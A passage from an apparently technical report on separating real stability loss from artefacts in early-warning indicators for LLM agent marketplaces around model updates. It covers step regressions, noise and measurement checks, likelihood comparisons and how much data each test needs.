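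Smith and colleagues warn that corrections such as subtracting the average of all the markets from each one can also erase real changes in stability. These would include a change caused by an update that strengthens feedback in every market. Markets whose agents run on another provider's model are a better comparison, as long as the observer reads them in the same way.

### Changes in what gets recorded

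The amount and selection of data can also create false trends. Rietkerk and colleagues demonstrated this with three simulations of 1,000 time steps, none of which contained any slowing:

| What changed over time | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| More data points, with interpolation across the gaps | Rose | Fell |
| More series in the average | Fell | Rose |
| More of the signal above a recording threshold | Rose | Rose |

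In the first simulation, the final window held about 20 times as many real data points as the first window. Interpolation fills gaps with smooth lines, so the early part of the record looked calmer and more persistent than it was. A dashboard that fills in missing hours would distort the early record of an agent population in the same way if logging improved over time.

The second simulation averaged up to 30 series that shared a signal but had independent noise. As more series became available, the noise cancelled out and the shared signal stood out. The same could happen when an observer gains access to more agents' offers.

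The opposite-directions rule fails in the third simulation. The signal averaged −1 for the first half and then climbed to 4, but the record included only values above zero. As more of the signal rose above zero, the variance, the autocorrelation and an estimate of the recovery rate all gave statistically significant false warnings.

A model update can raise the recorded variance and autocorrelation in one step, even when the true values don't change. Suppose a marketplace records how far the purchasing agents' average offer exceeds a reserve price, and records zero when the average is below that price. The average's resting level is one standard deviation below the reserve price until a new model raises it to one standard deviation above. The true variance and autocorrelation around the resting level stay at 1 and 0.5, but the recorded variance rises from 0.07 to 0.75 and the recorded autocorrelation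 from 0.31 to 0.48.

An ordinary level jump stops affecting the indicators once it leaves the window, but here both indicators stay at their new values for as long as the offers remain high. If the marketplace has kept the original offers, the analyst can show that the trend is false by computing the indicators from them.

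## Recognising an update that hides or causes a loss of stability

An update that moves the average, the noise or the readings can make a stable population look fragile. An update can also hide a loss of stability. If a new model immediately makes agents recover faster, it can cancel months of gradually slowing recovery and return the indicators to where they began.

### A drift that an update cancels

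Suppose that every week a few more owners of purchasing agents switch on a setting that tells the agents to match competitors' offers. The population's φ rises from 0.70 to 0.775 over 1,500 hours, or about two months. A provider-wide update then makes every agent more independent and cuts φ by 0.15, to 0.625. Owners keep switching on the setting at the same rate, and over the next 1,500 hours φ rises back to 0.70.

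| Hour | φ | Hours for a deviation to halve | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 1.47 |
| 1,500, just before the update | 0.775 | 2.7 | 1.88 |
| 1,500, just after the update | 0.625 | 1.5 | 1.23 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 1.47 |

The first and last rows match, although stability fell throughout both stretches. Trend statistics for the whole record also fail to show this loss. Kendall's τ for φ is zero, because the falls between the two stretches exactly offset the rises within them. A straight line fitted to all 3,000 hours slopes downwards, from about 0.74 to 0.66, as if the population were becoming more stable.

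The drift matters because it is still going on. At 0.05 per 1,000 hours, φ would reach 1 after another 6,000 hours, or about eight months. Without the update, it would do so after 3,000 hours. The update therefore delayed that point by about four months but did not remove the cause of the drift. φ may reach 1 sooner than eight months from now, because near a fold bifurcation much of the slowing comes late.

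To find the drift, the analyst has to split the record at the date of the update and look for a trend within each stretch. Over a stretch of 1,500 hours, the estimated rise has a standard error of about 0.06, nearly as large as the true rise of 0.075. A stretch twice as long would contain twice the rise and have a standard error of about 0.04, so waiting quickly improves the estimate, provided no further update interrupts the stretch.

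### Falling readings while recovery slows

A level jump raises both indicators until it leaves the rolling window. The indicators then fall, even if the agents are recovering more slowly each day. Suppose an update moves the purchasing agents' average offer by 2, and φ starts to rise by 0.05 every 100 hours from the same hour.

| Hours since the update | True φ | Variance in the window | Autocorrelation in the window |
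|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 2.02 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 1.31 | 0.65 |

Between hours 100 and 200, the measured autocorrelation drops by 0.20 while the true φ rises. An analyst who has correctly attributed the hump to the jump sees the hump end when expected, with the last reading less than one standard error above normal, and may well stop investigating. The reading is not clearly high again until around hour 400. Subtracting the jump at its known date avoids this problem because it removes the hump and leaves the slow rise.

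Quieter agents can hide a loss of stability too, since smaller disturbances lower the variance. The lower variance is not entirely misleading, because smaller disturbances are also less likely to push a population over the edge. For the fold equation, the average time until noise alone causes a collapse is about

(π/√r) × exp(8r^(3/2) / (3σ²))

With r = 0.04 and σ² = 0.005, this expected time is about 1,120 time units. An update that halves only σ² lengthens it to about 80,000, but one that halves both σ² and r shortens it to about 450. In the second case, the variance still falls by 29%, so the aggregate looks calmer even though the population's expected lifetime is less than half what it was. The autocorrelation between readings half a time unit apart rises from 0.82 to 0.87, but that is only about one standard error in a window of 200 readings.

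### A narrower valley

Both indicators can fall before a collapse even if the noise stays the same. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) explain this by picturing the system as a ball resting at the bottom of a valley, with a ridge between it and the next valley. The more sharply the valley floor curves upwards, the faster the ball returns after a push.

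As a fold bifurcation approaches, the valley gets flatter and the ball returns more slowly. If something squeezes the valley sideways without lowering the ridge, the walls become steeper, so the ball returns faster and strays less, but the ridge is closer. Titus and colleagues prove that squeezing the valley by a factor k multiplies the recovery rate by k² and divides the time to escape by k².

For the purchasing agents, a squeeze of 1.41 would double the recovery rate. Their φ would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and their variance from 1 to 0.5. An analyst would probably report a large improvement, even though the average time to collapse would have halved. An update might have this effect if the new model corrects small deviations faster but abandons negotiations sooner when offers stray.

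Titus and colleagues simulated a species that needs a minimum population to survive and is losing its territory. They ran 5,000 trials with constant noise. Variance and autocorrelation both dropped by more than half, and no population survived past time 871. (The paper defines autocorrelation without dividing by the variance, so part of the second drop repeats the first. The ordinary autocorrelation also falls when recovery speeds up, though.)

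An update can squeeze a valley and flatten it at the same time, and then the two effects on the indicators can cancel. Titus and colleagues use a valley whose height at x is, with the letters changed to avoid a clash,

k³x³ − ckx

A larger k squeezes the valley, and the fold occurs when c reaches zero. The recovery rate is 2k²√(3c).

| Valley | k | c | Recovery rate | Distance to the ridge | Height of the ridge |
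|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Squeezed | 1.41 | 3 | 12 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Closer to the fold | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

In the last row, both indicators have the same values as in the original valley, but the ridge is an eighth as high. Titus and colleagues concede that if a valley gets deeper as it narrows, the population may really be safer. A fall in the indicators after an update is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of where the edge is.

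### An average that misses the slow part

The observer may also be recording the wrong quantity. Suppose the purchasing agents negotiate delivery dates as well as prices, and the observer records only prices. If a new model sets prices independently but copies competitors' delivery dates, any loss of stability will occur in the delivery dates, and the observer will miss it.

More often, the recorded quantity contains some trace of the slow part. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* analyses a mixture of two independent components, one approaching a fold and the other fluctuating steadily. The variance of the mixture is the sum of the two variances, and its autocorrelation is the average of the two autocorrelations, weighted by variance. Suppose the slow component starts with a tenth of the variance, and the steady one has an autocorrelation of 0.5.

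| Distance to the fold already covered | Variance of the slow part, relative to its start | Variance of the mixture | Autocorrelation of the slow part | Autocorrelation of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 2 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 96% | 5 | 1.4 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The mixture eventually shows the warning, since its variance rises without limit and its autocorrelation rises towards 1 as it approaches the fold. But an analyst who waits for the variance to rise by 50% would get the alarm only after 97% of the distance to the fold has been covered, compared with 56% for the slow part alone.

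An analyst who mistakes the mixture for the slow part will also overestimate the distance left. Near a fold, the remaining distance is proportional to one over the square of the variance. For the last row, this gives an estimate of 1/1.4², or about half the original distance, when only 4% is left. The paper proves that the error is always an overestimate, and concludes that missing signals are not evidence of safety.

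*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) likewise states that correlations between readings at different times can warn of a transition only if the recorded quantity strongly reflects the pattern that is losing stability.

The disturbances have to reach that pattern too. Boettiger and colleagues describe an equation for a population of juveniles, adults and predators in which the indicators rose only in the juvenile numbers, and only when noise affected the juveniles alone. When the same noise affected all three groups, neither indicator rose before the collapse. An update that filters out one kind of news could therefore remove the warning without removing the danger. Recording several aggregates, such as prices, delivery terms and the share of agents refusing to trade, makes it harder to miss the slow part, but doesn't help if nothing disturbs that part.

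### How stable the population is, and whether stability is still falling

Some updates themselves lower stability. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a game that can be used to calculate how. Agents share a resource, such as a forest, and each round every agent harvests at either a restrained rate or twice that rate. If all agents harvest at the higher rate, they use up the whole stock in one round. Otherwise the remaining stock, R, grows by 2R(1 − R/K), up to the capacity K.

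If a constant share c of the agents show restraint, a fraction c/2 of the stock survives each harvest. Treating c as constant is a simplification, because the agents in the study could react to one another. When the stock is small, the survivors triple, so the stock can persist only if 1.5c is greater than 1, which means more than two thirds of the agents must show restraint. Above that threshold, the stock settles at (3c − 2)/c² of capacity, and a fraction φ = 2 − 1.5c of any small deviation from that level remains after each round.

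| Agents showing restraint | Resting stock (share of capacity) | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.65 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 60% | none | none |

If an update cuts restraint from 100% to 80% and nothing else happens, φ rises to 0.80 and stays there. The population is less stable than before but is not approaching a collapse. If restraint has instead been falling by a percentage point a week, φ also passes through 0.80 as it rises to 1. An analyst can't tell these cases apart from a single reading of 0.80, so they have to determine separately how stable the population is now and whether its stability is still falling.

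If the update caused the loss of stability, rolling it back should restore what was lost, but a rollback will not stop an erosion that has another cause. Even a one-off loss that has ended is harmful, because it leaves the population closer to the threshold. If restraint later starts to erode by one percentage point a week, a population at 100% has 33 weeks before it reaches the threshold, and a population at 80% has 13.

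A release can also start a gradual decline in stability. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could see which model and general instructions their peers used, and tended to copy the combinations that earned more. In the larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and the agents' total earnings were low. If a new model makes selfish instructions more profitable, stability might hardly change on the day of the release and then decline for months as users copy one another. An analyst who compared only the days just before and after the update would miss the decline.

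A population's margin can also change in ways that a recovery rate does not capture. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) measures the margin separately for each model by adding agents who never change their choice and finding the smallest minority of them that can overturn an established majority.

### A jump past the edge

Suppose an update cuts restraint in the shared forest from 90% to 60% in one step. Before the update, φ is steady at 0.65. Afterwards, the forest has no resting stock to return to. Boettiger and colleagues include large, rapid outside changes among the causes of collapse that should produce no slowing beforehand. Steady indicators before a collapse are therefore not evidence that the update didn't cause it.

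A delay between an update and a collapse is also weak evidence that the update wasn't the cause. With 60% restraint, a full stock still has 14% left after ten rounds. With 66%, just below the threshold, it takes more than 150 rounds to fall below 1%. By then the update may have left the rolling window and been forgotten. A provider who notices early can still reverse the change, because any remaining stock regrows once enough agents show restraint again.

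A sudden change can cause a collapse without taking the parameter past a bifurcation. Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith (2026) demonstrated this in *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, using a tube containing an electrically heated grid. When they raised the voltage slowly, the tube stayed quiet until about 2.26 volts, when a loud tone began that lasted until they had slowly lowered the voltage to about 2.08 volts. Between those voltages, the tube could be either quiet or loud.

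They then raised the voltage to 2.16 volts slowly in ten trials, and the tube stayed quiet in all of them, but the tone started in all ten trials where the voltage jumped there from 0.50 volts in 0.3 milliseconds. Their equations suggest that the jump heats the grid so abruptly that its temperature crosses a separate threshold, although they had no thermometer fast enough to check. In an agent population, the agents' memories or inventories might have the same role as the grid's temperature.

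The fold equation shows how the speed of an update can decide the outcome. Suppose an update moves both the resting level and the edge upwards by δ, so that

dx/dt = r − (x − δ)²

The recovery rate at the new resting level is the same as before, so this is a pure level jump. With r = 0.25, the resting level is 1 unit above the edge. If δ is 1.2 and the change is immediate, the population is then 0.2 below the new edge and collapses. If the provider spreads the change evenly over five time units, the level moves by 0.24 per unit, and the population survives because it can follow any movement slower than r.

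A level jump is therefore harmless only if it is small compared with the distance to the edge. The purchasing agents stayed stable after a jump of any size because their equation has no edge. In a population that has an edge, a staged release gives the agents time to adjust and the indicators time to respond.

### Experiments with changed agents

Zhang and colleagues' simulated town, CIVA, is the most direct test of whether changing agents' instructions alters the margin before a collapse. The main runs started with 25 agents. To estimate the margin, Zhang and colleagues used separate runs of different sizes and plotted the average daily change in population against the number of agents. The fitted curve crosses zero at the stable population size and again at a smaller size, below which the population collapses. The margin is the distance between these two sizes. A prompt rejecting benevolence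 removed most of the margin, a prompt rejecting power removed less of it, and a prompt rejecting tradition widened it slightly.

These results show how stable each town was, but not whether its stability was changing. In one less obvious result, agents that rejected power resisted hierarchy so firmly that they had little incentive to expand, and their town's population declined.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of agents that received a prompt, from none to all in steps of 25 percentage points. The average population over a run sometimes changed abruptly between one share and the next. The paper is inconsistent about where this happened. Its main text puts the break for rejecting benevolence near 25%, but an appendix puts the breaks for benevolence and tradition near 50%. With 15 agents and three runs at each share, the data can hardly show which is right. Still, the abrupt changes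 also appeared with a Mistral model. They suggest that a staged release could be safe at one share and dangerous at the next, so a provider that paused halfway would learn little about the effects of completing the release.

Prompts are an imperfect stand-in for updates, and these were extreme. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, the prompt rejecting benevolence lowered GPT-4o's score for that value from 5.5 to 1.2. A routine update is unlikely to change a model's values that much. Zhang and colleagues also warn against treating the thresholds as constants, because they depend on the model.

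The autocorrelations are all above 0.95 and match the order of the margins, but they are weak evidence of slow recovery because the towns were still growing or shrinking. A town that grew by exactly one agent a day would have a correlation of 1 between each day's population and the next, however quickly it recovered from disturbances.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) comes closer to a real update by comparing models with their successors. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better by cooperating than by exploiting each other. In simulated populations of 12 agents, the more successful types spread until only one was left. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents,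 starting from eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral ones. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

| Models compared | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6, no errors | 36% | 12% |
| The same, with errors | 41% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini, no errors | 66% | 22% |
| The same, with errors | 59% | 52% |

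If aggression had no effect on success, about 67% of the runs would end this way. The older figures come from a study that did not report its sampling error, so the difference between 59% and 52% may be due to chance. The figures also measure where a population ends up, not its recovery rate.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, the aggressive share without errors rose from 50% to 59% between the two Claude models but fell from 49% to 28% between the two OpenAI models. Across the whole study, the outcome was more closely associated with the provider than with the model's generation. Moving agents to another company's model may therefore change the population more than accepting an upgrade from the same company.

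A test without errors can easily make an upgrade look safer than it is. Populations of the newer Claude model were much less likely than those of the older one to turn aggressive when there were no errors, but they were more likely to do so when there were errors, as there will be in any real market.

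## Estimating recovery speed before and after the update

An update can move the average, change the noise and slow the recovery at once. If the analyst knows the update's date from a source other than the series, they can estimate all three changes with one regression.

### The step regression

Let D be 0 for hours before the update and 1 for hours after it. The regression predicts each reading from the previous one:

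x(t+1) = a + φx(t) + cD + gDx(t) + error

D refers to the hour of x(t+1). Before fitting, the analyst subtracts the pre-update average from every reading, which makes a close to zero. The other coefficients have these meanings:

- φ has its usual meaning and applies before the update.
- g is the change in φ, so φ + g applies after the update.
- c reflects a jump in the resting level. If the level moves by δ, then c = δ(1 − φ − g), which is how far the average moves towards the new level in the first hour.

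Subtracting the old average before running the regression keeps a change in φ from looking like a change in level. Suppose the purchasing agents' offers average 20, and an update raises φ from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing that average. In the raw data, the constant term is 20(1 − φ), which falls from 10 to 4. The regression then gives c = −6, which looks like a large level jump.

Suppose an update raises the average by 2 while φ stays at 0.5, and the analyst has 100 hours of data on each side. A regression on x(t) alone estimates φ at about 0.75, the same inflated value as the lag-1 autocorrelation. Adding cD brings the estimate of φ back to about 0.5 and gives c = 1, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.17 respectively. Dividing c by 1 − φ recovers the jump of 2. If the analyst also adds gDx(t), the estimate of g is near zero, with a standard error of 0.12.

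The regression so far treats φ as constant on each side of the update. To find out whether recovery is still slowing, the analyst lets φ change linearly over time. If u is the number of hours since the update, negative before it, adding the terms b(1 − D)ux(t) and b′Dux(t) gives φ a slope of b before the update and b′ after it. The coefficient φ is then the value just before the update, and g is the jump at the update.

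| Explanation | c | g | b | b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | not 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback change | 0 | not 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuing approach to a threshold | 0 | 0 | positive | positive |
| Update that starts an approach | 0 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| Update that hides an approach | 0 | negative | positive | positive |

(A zero means an estimate within about two standard errors of zero.)

Mixed cases combine the patterns in these rows. In the earlier example, where an update cancelled a drift, the regression would give g = −0.15 and a slope of 0.05 per 1,000 hours both before and after the update.

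In *Bayesian analysis of early warning signals using a time-dependent model*, Myrvoll-Nilsen, Hallali and Rypdal (2025) fit a model in which φ drifts in a straight line and there is no update. In tests on simulated series of 500 readings, the method reported a rise in 54 of 9,000 series in which φ was constant or falling, and missed 669 of 8,000 in which it was rising. With 1,000 readings per series, it missed 321. Most of the simulated rises were 0.4 or more over the whole series, so a rise in a real population would usually be harder to detect.

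Allowing for drift also makes the jump harder to measure. The regression must extend a sloping line to the update date from each side, and a fitted line is least certain at its ends. This doubles the standard error of g, so the same precision requires four times as much data.

### Finding a noise change

The regression's errors are estimates of the hourly noise, so the analyst can compare their variance before and after the update. For the purchasing agents, this variance is normally 0.75. If an update doubles the variance of the noise, the error variance rises to 1.5 while φ stays at 0.5. If φ rises to 0.8 instead, the variance of the offers more than doubles, but the error variance stays at 0.75. With 100 hours of data from before the update and 100 from after, the two error variances have to differ by a factor of about 1.5 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

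This comparison also detects the misleading case in which agents follow one another more closely but react less to news, so the variance of their average offer falls while recovery slows. The regression estimates the two changes separately, with φ rising by 0.3 and the noise variance falling from 0.75 to 0.3.

Some published methods do not estimate the noise separately, so they can mistake stronger noise for slower recovery. Two analyses of Greenland ice cores reported rising autocorrelation before several abrupt warmings, but both assumed that the strength of the noise never changed, so their equations could explain a rise in variance only by slower recovery. In *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series*, Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue (2026) let the noise vary in one of these methods. The only significant rise in autocorrelation that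 remained was in a series of just 70 readings, and they consider it spurious.

They also split a record of Atlantic sea temperatures at two dates where its variance changed. Their measure of memory, which is 0.5 for a series with none and approaches 1 as memory gets longer, rose from 0.61 to 0.92 over the full record but only from 0.64 to 0.80 in the middle section. The changes in variance may explain much of the apparent rise, though the middle section still showed some.

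### Following a resting level that keeps moving

A resting level can also drift or follow a daily cycle. Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, estimate the recovery rate and a moving resting level in a single regression:

(x(t+Δ) − x(t))/Δ = −λx(t) + m(t) + error

The left side is the rate of change between two neighbouring readings, λ is the recovery rate, and m(t) accounts for the resting level and its movement. The analyst chooses the form of m(t) in advance. Sine and cosine waves with a 24-hour period can describe a daily cycle, and a term proportional to time can describe a steady drift. The standard error of λ then includes the uncertainty about the resting level.

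For hourly readings, this is the earlier regression with x(t) subtracted from both sides, so λ = 1 − φ. Smith and colleagues use waves, straight lines and curves for m(t), but not steps. The cD term extends their method by letting the level jump on the date of the update, and they did not test this extension.

They tested the method on simulated data with a seasonal cycle. Its estimates were close to those from the same system without the cycle, while three common ways of removing the cycle beforehand distorted the recovery rate. They also applied it to a glacier that was about to surge. If m(t) has no term for the glacier's acceleration, λ can fall simply because the glacier is speeding up, so the fall is no longer evidence of slower recovery. Omitting a step in m(t) at the date of an update causes the same problem.

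The regression can also use records with gaps. Liu and colleagues point out that a missing reading removes two of the hourly pairs needed for the lag-1 autocorrelation. In the regression, the analyst can replace those two pairs with one pair of readings taken two hours apart.

However, the spacing between readings affects λ. The purchasing agents have a λ of 0.5 when the observer records them hourly. If the observer switches to one reading every three hours, an eighth of a deviation remains at the next reading, so λ is (1 − 0.125)/3, or 0.29 per hour. The population seems to recover more slowly, though only the logging has changed. Smith and colleagues correct for this by converting λ to a continuous rate:

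α = −ln(1 − λΔ)/Δ

Both schedules then give 0.69 per hour. In the ice-core data, uneven spacing had produced misleading signs of slowing before abrupt warmings, and the evidence was inconclusive after the correction.

Whether the jump arrives gradually or all at once can also matter. If the agents move to a new level, their average covers a share 1 − φ of the distance in the first hour. If the observer starts reading the offers differently, the full jump δ appears at once, which leaves an extra error of φδ in that hour. For a jump of 2 and φ = 0.5, this error is 1, not much larger than the ordinary hourly noise. For a jump of 10 it is 5, and the analyst should give that hour its own marker. A large extra error in the first hour is a hint that the measurement changed rather than the agents.

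### Reading errors and noise with a memory

Random reading errors with variance R lower the slope of x(t+1) on x(t) just as they lower the lag-1 autocorrelation, from φ to φV/(V + R). They therefore make recovery look faster than it is, and the estimated recovery rate is

λ = 1 − φV/(V + R)

This is never below the true rate, 1 − φ. With V = 1, φ = 0.8 and R = 1, the regression gives 0.6 when the true rate is 0.2. The regression overestimates the rate because a reading that is high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, which it counts as a quick recovery.

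Smith and colleagues write that measurement noise biases λ downwards, which is inconsistent with their description of the estimate as an upper bound on stability. The algebra supports the upper bound. They call the estimate conservative, but an upper bound can overstate stability, which is dangerous for an analyst watching for a collapse.

Reading errors distort the comparison less if they stay the same across the update. With R = 0.5 throughout, a true rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.8 appears as a rise from 0.33 to 0.64, so g is still about 0.3. If R changes at the update, g can differ from zero even if the agents have not changed.

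A useful check is to add x(t−1) to the regression, after allowing for any level jump. Its coefficient should be zero if the working equation is right. Reading errors make it positive (about 0.19 when V = 1, φ = 0.8 and R = 1). Noise with an hour-to-hour correlation ρ makes it negative (−φρ, which is −0.2 for φ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4). With 200 readings the standard error is about 0.07, so either value would usually be distinguishable from zero. A positive coefficient can also mean that the agents respond to offers from two hours ago.

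If reading errors are the problem, the analyst can divide the covariance at a lag of two hours by the covariance at one hour. Independent errors affect neither covariance, so the ratio is φ²V/(φV) = φ. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.15 for 200 readings in the example with R = 1.

### Comparing complete explanations

The analyst can also write each explanation as a complete equation and compare how well the equations fit the data. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) does this for a stable system and one approaching a fold at a steady pace. The comparison uses the likelihood, the probability of the data under an equation with its best-fitting parameters. The deviance is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and a large deviance favours the approaching fold.

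A deviance does not come with an error rate, so they estimate one by simulation:

1. Fit both equations to the data and calculate the deviance.
2. Simulate 500 new series from each fitted equation.
3. Fit both equations to every simulated series and calculate its deviance.
4. See whether the observed deviance looks more like those from the stable equation or those from the approaching fold.

If the two sets of simulated deviances overlap heavily, the data cannot separate the explanations, however well one of them fits.

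They applied this method to a simulated population that was heading for collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an ice-core record from before the end of a glacial period. For comparison, they measured how steadily rolling-window variance rose. The table shows the share of simulated approaches to collapse that each method detected when set to raise false alarms in 5% of stable series.

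| Data | Readings | Rising variance | Likelihood comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

In the water-flea and ice-core data, rising variance did no better than chance. The likelihood comparison did much better, but it still missed two thirds of the approaches in the shortest series. When Boettiger and Hastings instead fixed the share of approaches to be detected, the likelihood comparison did worse than variance on the simulated population, with a false-alarm rate of 55% compared with 49%.

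The observed deviances were 5.1, 6.0 and 83.9. The Akaike information criterion, a common score that penalises extra parameters, would have favoured the approaching fold in all three cases. Boettiger and Hastings object that this score does not measure the chance of a false alarm or a missed collapse, which differed greatly between the three data sets.

The error rates are a best case, because every simulated series came from one of the two candidate equations. The 100% for the ice core means that 121 readings were enough to tell these two equations apart. It does not rule out a third explanation, such as an update.

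### Adding the update as a candidate

For an agent population, the third candidate model is a stable system whose parameters jump on the recorded date of the update. The analyst fits it alongside the other two, simulates 500 series from each of the three models, and fits all three to every simulated series. The simulations matter even more here because the model with the jump and the model approaching a loss of stability each have a parameter that the other lacks, so standard tables for likelihood tests do not apply.

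An analyst who leaves out the step equation can confidently mistake an update for a loss of stability. Suppose an update raises the purchasing agents' φ from 0.5 to 0.8, nothing else changes, and the analyst has 200 hours of data from each side of the update. An approach equation in which φ rises in a straight line beats the constant equation by an average deviance of about 12, twice the value for the water fleas. The step equation beats the approach equation by only about 4.5, and the approach equation would still fit better in roughly one such series in seven. Twice as much data would cut that to about one in 16.

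All the candidate equations should allow the noise to change on the date of the update. If only the step equation allows this, the comparison will favor it whenever the noise changes, even in a population that is approaching a threshold.

A fourth candidate combines a step with an approach. Myrvoll-Nilsen and colleagues describe a related equation in which φ stays constant until a break point and then starts to drift, and they demonstrate it on simulated data. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted the ocean record with a stable period followed by a steady approach, and their two methods gave start dates of 1924 and 1927 for the approach. They had to estimate the start date from the series, but an analyst who suspects an update can fix it in advance.

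Some more recent comparisons do not include a step. Masuda fits two curves to the variance, a straight line and a power law that rises without limit at the threshold. The method raises an alarm when the power law fits clearly better at three successive points. An update could plausibly trigger a false alarm, because a variance that is flat for most of the record and then jumps resembles a late, steep rise more than a straight line.

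### How many hours the comparison needs

For n readings, the standard error of φ is √((1 − φ²)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. The number of readings needed on each side is therefore

n = 2.8² × ((1 − φ₁²) + (1 − φ₂²))/(φ₂ − φ₁)²

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the values before and after the update.

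| Change in φ | Hours needed on each side | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 97 | 4 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 430 | 18 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 680 | 28 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1,090 | 45 |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | 2,970 | 124 |

If the record before the update is very long, almost all the uncertainty comes from the period after it. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.8 then requires about 280 hours (12 days) of data from after the update.

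Continued slowing of recovery takes longer to detect than a single step. A steady rise in φ from 0.7 to 0.8 requires about 4,100 hours of data in total, three times as many as a step of that size in the middle of the record. In the first 200 hours after an update, the analyst can compare the first 100 with the last 100, but this reliably detects only changes of about 0.34 or more. For a rise, the threshold is nearer 0.30 because the standard error shrinks as φ grows. Failing to find a trend in the first week is therefore very weak evidence that recovery has stopped slowing.

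Rolling windows are even less sensitive. In simulations with noise whose memory fades very slowly, Sørbye and colleagues compared their model, fitted to the whole series, with the trend in a rolling-window estimate. With 200 readings, the fitted model detected 29% of the real increases in memory and the rolling window detected 18%. With 1,000 readings, they detected 67% and 43%. Many of the increases were small, which partly explains the low rates.

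Short records also bias φ. *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions* (2009) describes the usual estimate as biased towards zero, especially when φ is close to 1. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) gives the approximate size of the bias as

−(1 + 3φ)/n

This matters most when the periods before and after the update have different lengths. Suppose φ is 0.8 throughout, and the analyst has 2,000 hours of data from before the update and 100 from after it. The expected estimates are about 0.80 and 0.77, so the update seems to have sped up recovery slightly. Adding (1 + 3φ)/n to each estimate removes most of the difference, though according to the 2020 paper this correction is too crude for very small samples. If the analyst estimates a level jump or a straight-line drift together with a single φ, the bias grows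 to about −(2 + 4φ)/n.

Near a threshold, a small standard error for φ can also make the recovery rate look more precisely estimated than it is. With 200 readings, the standard error of φ falls from 0.061 at φ = 0.5 to 0.031 at φ = 0.9, but the standard error of the recovery rate, −ln φ, rises from 18% of the rate to 32%. Very close to φ = 1, ordinary significance tests fail, and the analyst needs special critical values such as Perron's.

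Recording more often than hourly does not improve the estimate much. Under the approximation that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use, if the agents acted continuously, the standard error of the recovery rate α over a period T could not fall much below √(2α/T), however many readings the observer took. For α = 0.22 per hour and T = 200 hours, that limit is 0.047, and hourly readings already give 0.053.

Data from several independent markets help more. With 50 markets, each with its own resting level and 100 hours of data on each side of the update, the standard error of a common change from 0.7 to 0.8 is 0.013. Pooling does not reduce the short-record bias, because the estimates from every market share it. If the markets react to the same news, they also provide less information than 50 independent ones.

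The time between updates limits how much data the analyst can collect. Going by the probing studies, a model changes detectably about once every five to 13 months. Five months of hourly data on each side of an update are enough to detect a change in φ of about 0.05 near φ = 0.7. Within one five-month stretch, the analyst can reliably detect a steady drift in φ only if it totals at least about 0.11.

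Changes to the surrounding product can come much faster. The six dated events in the Claude Code case were 3 to 22 days apart, so no gap provided the 28 days needed to tell 0.7 from 0.8 between neighbouring stretches. An analyst who merged several stretches to get more data would be averaging over different versions of the product.

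## Testing the old and new versions directly

With recorded data, an analyst may need four weeks on each side of an update to distinguish φ = 0.7 from φ = 0.8, and the provider may change the model again before then. If both versions are still available, experiments are quicker. They also let the analyst change the model while keeping everything else the same, which rarely happens in a live market.

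### Measuring how agents respond

The feedback weight b is a property of the agents, so the analyst can measure it before deploying the new version. For the purchasing agents, the analyst sends each version the usual prompt and changes only last hour's average offer, setting it 2 units above the customary price in half the prompts and 2 units below in the other half. If the old version's offers differ by 2 units between the two halves, b is 2/4, or 0.5. If the new version's offers differ by 3.2 units, b is 0.8. The analyst would then predict that φ will jump from 0.5 to 0.8 and that the recovery rate will fall from 0.69 to 0.22 per hour.

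With 1,600 prompts per version, the standard error of b is 0.025 if individual offers have a variance of 4. This distinguishes a b of 0.7 from one of 0.8 about as reliably as 680 hours of market data on each side of the update. Some prompts with intermediate averages will show whether the response is linear.

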